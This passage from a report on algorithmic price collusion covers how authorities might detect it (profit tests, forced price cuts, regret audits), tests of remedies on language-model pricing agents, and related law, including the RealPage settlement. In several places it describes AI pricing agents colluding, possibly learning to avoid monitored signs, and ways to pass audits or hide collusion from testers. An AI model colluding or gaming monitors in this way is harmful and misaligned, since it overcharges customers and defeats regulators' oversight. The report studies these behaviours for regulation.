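With such data, researchers could look for natural versions of the deviations they force in simulations. For example, a software fault might make one dealer quote too narrow a spread for ten minutes. If its rivals narrowed their spreads in response, kept them narrow after the fault ended, and later widened them again, punishment would be a plausible explanation. If they didn't respond but still charged more than their costs, learning bias would be more likely, though preference trading could produce the same pattern.

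For informed traders, the natural counterpart of the extra order in Dou and colleagues' simulation is a large trade unrelated to news, such as an index fund buying a stock that has just joined its index. Rivals should sell if they think the purchase has made the stock too expensive. Under a price trigger, the programs would instead trade more heavily on later news, whether good or bad, and then return to smaller orders. Researchers could usefully study options that are about to expire, because their final value soon becomes public and can be compared with the earlier price.

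A dealer's response to a rival's quote is harder to interpret than a shop's response to a rival's price, because the quote may contain information about the security's value. If one dealer raises its bid, others may raise theirs because they suspect that it has good news. Looking at both bids and asks helps distinguish this from a price war, since good news should push both up, whereas a price war should push bids up and asks down.

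## Detection, prevention and the law

A competition authority can look for collusion in the programs' profits, in their reactions to a price cut, or in the profitable opportunities they pass up. The tests it can run depend on its access, which may cover all the code, training data and past prices, or only some of the prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* treats access as a policy choice, because rules that make collusion easier to detect also expose firms' confidential data and methods.

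### Testing profits and reactions

The authority needs each seller's costs and a good estimate of how customers respond to prices to compare profits with the competitive and cartel benchmarks. Even then, it learns only that profits are high. The comparison could wrongly flag generators on a congested power grid, which can earn high profits without colluding. It would miss the Gemini sellers that settled on a price of 3.00, because they charged so much that they earned less than they would have under competition.

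Looking at each seller's prices separately can miss coordination between them. In the market from the first section, suppose each seller charges €10 on half of all days and €14 on the rest. Each earns an average of €132 a day if they choose their days independently and €136 if they always choose the same days, although neither seller's own prices look any different. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs profitable conduct in which each seller's prices follow the competitive pattern, and finds that tests of price levels flag it no more often than honest sellers' conduct.

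An authority can test whether punishment keeps profits high by forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, but it would need working copies of the trained programs. Programs that keep prices high through learning bias would pass this test, as would a seller that draws its prices at random and ignores its rival.

Results from such a test may not hold in the real market. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that commercial programs take in so much data that an authority could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A firm could also hide the conditions under which its program colludes, much as Volkswagen evaded emissions tests.

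### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang instead propose checking whether a seller's records are consistent with competition. They measure calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one, given the market conditions at the time.

If both sellers in the example charge €14, each earns €144 a day. If one had charged €11 instead, it would have earned €162, so its regret is €18 a day. If both charge €10, neither could have earned more at another price, so the regret is zero. The audit's result doesn't depend on why a seller passed up the €18, so it can catch both punishment-based and learning-bias collusion.

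The authority also has to know what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. In the original audit, the seller's program occasionally tries every price and records the price, the probability of choosing it and the sales. If it charges €11 on 5% of days, the auditor gives each of those days 20 times its normal weight to estimate what charging €11 every day would have earned.

Some competitive sellers would fail this requirement simply because they never charge certain prices, for example because they charge $2.99 but never $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) lets sellers leave prices out, but has the auditor assume the sales at those prices that would make the seller's regret highest. Suppose a seller in the example sold 12 units at €14 and 20 at €10, and never tried €11. It would have sold between 12 and 20 units at €11, so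 the auditor would assume 20. The seller passes only if its regret is low even on that assumption.

The 2025 paper also shows why the audit considers a replacement for each price separately. A weaker audit would check only whether one fixed price would have earned more over the whole period. In the paper's example, one seller manipulates the other's learning program, which is of a common type, into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers profit, and both pass the weaker audit.

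The stricter audit should also catch one of the sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model of high prices without threats. In the simple version, the seller that draws its price at random fails, because it earns about €0.125 on average but could earn almost €0.50 by always charging slightly less than its rival's €0.50. The rival passes because it is earning as much as it can, so the audit works in this market only if every seller has to pass.

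### What the audit lets through

The auditor may not know the seller's costs. Under the original proposal, a seller passes if its prices would be competitive for at least one cost in a range the auditor accepts. In the example, the true cost is €2 a unit and both sellers charge €14.

| Highest cost the auditor accepts | Lowest regret the seller can claim |
|---|---|
| €2 | €18 a day |
| €3 | €12.50 a day |
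| €5 | €4.50 a day |
| €8 | Zero |

Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices. The sellers' regret was high when the auditor allowed only costs close to the true one, but low when it allowed much higher costs. The authority would therefore have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, which makes a simple pass-or-fail rule less appealing. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

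An informed trader's regret depends on its forecast of the asset's value, just as a seller's regret depends on its cost. In the earlier trading example, a trader that buys 30 units of an asset it knows to be worth €112 has a regret of €22.50, because buying 45 would have earned that much more. If it can claim to have believed the asset was worth €109, its calculated regret is zero. An audit of trading programs would therefore need forecasts that firms recorded when they traded.

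The audit may also need a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result, up to a constant factor:

(k × p / (α × r))² × log(k/δ)

Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest price, α is the lowest probability of trying any price, r is the regret the authority tolerates and δ is the chance of a wrong result. Sellers with regret of at most r pass, and those with more than 2r fail. With 15 prices, α at 1%, r at 5% of the highest price and δ at 5%, the formula gives about five billion rounds, which would take a shop that reprices every five minutes almost 50,000 years. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need far fewer rounds. With five prices, α at 10% and r at 10% of the highest price, the formula gives about a million rounds, or 11 years, but the program would spend half its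 time experimenting.

| Test | What the authority needs | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Profit against benchmarks | Costs and customer demand | Why profits are high, and collusion that fails to raise them |
| Forced price cut | Working copies of the trained programs | Learning bias, and high prices without threats |
| Regret audit | Records of prices, sales and price probabilities, and a narrow range of possible costs | Sellers that act as if their costs were higher or ignore information |

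The regret audit also failed to separate the coordinated sellers in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* from honest ones.

### Rewarding price cuts

An online marketplace can make collusion harder by showing customers the cheaper seller first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), in theory and with Q-learning sellers.

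In the earlier example of punishment, each seller earns €12 a day at high prices and €8 in a price war, while a lone undercutter earns €18. Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. If the marketplace's ranking raises the undercutter's profit to €24, the threshold rises to 0.75, so patient sellers could still collude. If the marketplace also keeps favouring the seller that cut its price first, and that seller earns €10 a day during the price war, the threshold rises to 0.86. If that seller earned €12 or more a day during the price war, even the most patient sellers couldn't sustain collusion.

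Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest likewise found that the best results may require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. These rules disadvantage customers who prefer the less prominent product, and they work only if the marketplace's operator wants lower prices.

### Fines for language-model sellers

*Institutional AI* also tested public rules with automatic penalties in its two-product market, where firms collude by each withdrawing from one product. It compared three conditions, with 90 runs each: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and a published system of warnings, fines and suspensions.

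In the third condition, a simple program checks each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. The first violation brings a warning, and later ones bring fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then possibly a suspension. Firms that return to competition can earn credits that reduce later fines.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
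|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with at least strong market division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced market division in all six combinations of models. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, but more than half of the runs still ended with at least moderate market division.

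The fines alone may not explain the fall in market division. Each round, the agents also received notices explaining what the system monitored and how to return to good standing. The system judged them partly by the same measures the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may have learned to avoid the monitored signs. The paper acknowledges that agents could game fixed thresholds.

Detection was also much easier than in a real market, because the experiment's program had access to every firm's output in every round, which few authorities have. The paper's condition for deterrence is that the chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the gain from colluding. In the example with prices of €10 and €14, collusion adds €16 a day to each seller's profit. A fine of 35% of the day's €144 profit would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 32%. At a 10%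 chance, the penalty would have to be at least €160, more than a full day's profit.

### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The first warned agents in their instructions that the market was being monitored. The second deducted expected damages from profits, based on the chance of detection and how much the seller had overcharged so far. The third added another seller that set its prices at random around the competitive level.

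The table shows results for agents given the profit text, the instructions that led to higher prices in the original experiment. Garra's index compares prices, while the index used elsewhere in this report compares profits. The profit figures are calculated by assuming that both sellers charge the average price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index from prices | Index from profits | Runs above the competitive price |
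|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | – | 0 of 7 |

Damages brought prices close to the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents how the deductions worked. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. By the end, the deductions averaged about 5% of profit. Garra based this remedy on a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually charges, while a fixed fine doesn't change it.

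The regulator in the experiment had to know the competitive price and the cartel price to calculate the deductions. A real authority would face the same problem as in the profit test. It would also have to charge sellers continuously, more like a tax than a lawsuit. If its benchmark were wrong, it would penalise sellers for ordinary price increases.

The extra seller had the largest effect, but it took customers from the other two sellers in addition to disrupting their coordination. It also pushed their prices below the new competitive level of about 1.38, which honest sellers may be unable to sustain. In a real market, someone would have to run and finance this seller. Each remedy was tested in only seven runs, all with one model, so the ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the exact figures.

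These experiments all concern goods markets. In the simulations of market makers, reducing the tick size, the obvious remedy in trading, could widen spreads unless the programs experimented more.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Hartline and colleagues cite American rulings from 1939 and 1946 that found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. Later decisions set a stricter standard for finding collusion illegal, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can still infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices are not enough without evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions by the firms.

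One reason is that courts have no obvious remedy. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The regret audit comes close to requiring this. A seller that stays at €14 today because it expects a price cut to start a price war tomorrow fails the audit, because the audit compares only what each price would have earned that day. Supporters of the audit have to argue that a rule that would be unreasonable for a shopkeeper is reasonable for a program. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing programs can already meet the standard whatever their rivals do.

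European Union law also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. The conduct of two programs that learn separately from public prices would be hard to classify as either an agreement or a concerted practice.

### Harrington's proposal to ban certain algorithms

In 2018, Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything. An authority can inspect a program's code or run it to see how it responds, whereas a court cannot directly observe a manager's thinking. For example, the law could ban programs that punish a rival for cutting its price.

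Hartline and colleagues object that checking code requires expensive experts and could leak trade secrets, and that a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave. The authority could find a punishment strategy by running the program but, as described earlier, could never be sure that none existed.

Punishment is also hard to distinguish from competition. A petrol station that immediately matches every price cut may be keeping prices high or trying not to lose customers. A ban on punishment would not cover learning-bias collusion. Since a learning program can change after the authority approves it, a single inspection would not be enough.

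Another proposal, from Ezrachi and Stucke, is to limit market transparency and the data that algorithms may use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach for sellers that change their prices at different times, because collusion then depends strongly on the information the programs respond to. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, hiding the previous price ended collusion among informed traders when there was little noise. But hiding prices in a real financial market would harm everyone who uses them to judge what an asset is worth.

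*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) suggests that firms should have to show that they tuned their programs independently. In its simulations, when designers each chose the best settings for their own firm, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. This requirement would help to expose designers who coordinate, but Dou and colleagues found that traders choosing their own learning rates could still settle on less advanced programs that left more room for collusion.

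### The RealPage cases

The leading American cases concern shared software. In August 2024, the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to competing landlords, and in January 2025 they added six property managers. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their prices. The government therefore relied on existing law on agreements and did not have to prove that a program had learned to collude.

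The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge signed off on it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use competitors' non-public data.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases.
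- RealPage cannot stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

The settlement binds only RealPage, and it still allows the company's software to use public data. A program that reads competitors' advertised rents and learns how they respond could therefore comply with the settlement's data limits, even though Q-learning sellers have learned to collude from this kind of information.

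RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing in the federal settlement, and North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved it, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reported that a court in Tennessee approved separate settlements with renters in October 2026. The fund is worth $359,925,000. The defendants deny the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether the software broke the law.

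At the earlier estimate of $25 a month per flat, the fund would cover the extra rent on about 170,000 flats over the seven years of the settlement, before legal fees. If the software affected many more flats, the payment would do little to deter others.

### California and New York

California's law on pricing algorithms took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term (Morgan Lewis, 2025). The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends, but does not define coercion.

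The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that lawmakers were targeting shared software. A program that one firm builds for itself does not meet the definition. A language model that two rivals both ask for prices might meet it if they give the model each other's prices, but the rivals would break this law only if there was also an agreement or coercion.

The law also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

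New York's law covers only rental housing but goes further within it. The law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), took effect on 15 December 2025. It concerns software that collects rents or similar data from at least two landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that landlords dealt with each other.

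The New York law doesn't distinguish between public and confidential data. A landlord's own program that gathers competitors' advertised rents might therefore fall under it if a court decides that reading an advertisement counts as collecting data from its owner. This is the closest either state's law comes to covering programs that learn independently. Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle have also restricted rent-setting software, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*.

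### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee, and it cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming the software. This doesn't make tacit collusion illegal, because a violation still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

UK law makes a similar distinction. In a 2018 paper on pricing algorithms, the Competition and Markets Authority considered competitors' use of the same software or data supplier a more immediate risk than programs that learn to collude by themselves.

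| Rule | Shared software | Programs that learn independently |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on agreements | Covered if firms agreed to coordinate through it | Not covered without an agreement |
| RealPage settlement | Covers RealPage's products | Not covered |
| California | Covered if there is an agreement or coercion | Not covered |
| New York | Covered for rental housing | Possibly covered for rental housing, if they collect rivals' rents |
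| EU competition law | Covered if there is an agreement or concerted practice | Probably not covered |

### Securities law and financial regulators

Competition law also applies to securities dealers, as the Nasdaq case showed, but it again requires an agreement. Securities law separately prohibits market manipulation. The main US rules generally require intent, such as an intent to mislead others or induce them to buy or sell. The EU's rules can apply without intent if trading gives a misleading signal or keeps a price at an artificial level.

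Collusion by restraint fits these rules poorly. An informed trader that buys 30 units instead of 40 places a genuine order and makes no false statement. A dealer that quotes a wide spread is offering to trade at the prices it shows. A European regulator could argue that the resulting price is artificial, but it would have to show what the competitive price would have been and explain why a cautious trader may not place a small order.

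The planning programs in the later work of Dou, Goldstein and Ji would be easier to challenge because their trading resembles a familiar form of manipulation. They buy until the price is above the asset's value and then sell to momentum traders. An American prosecutor would still struggle to prove intent if the firm had only set its program to maximise profit and didn't know what strategy the program had learned.

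In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading programs could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their managers intending it or knowing about it. Neither this warning nor a November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, created a new offence. The Board's report focused more on other dangers, such as many firms trading alike because they rely on the same models and suppliers.

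EU rules on algorithmic trading already apply to programs that learn on their own. Firms must test their algorithms and keep controls on them, and high-frequency traders must store records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. The rules are meant to prevent disorderly trading and market abuse, but the records would also help an authority look for collusion.
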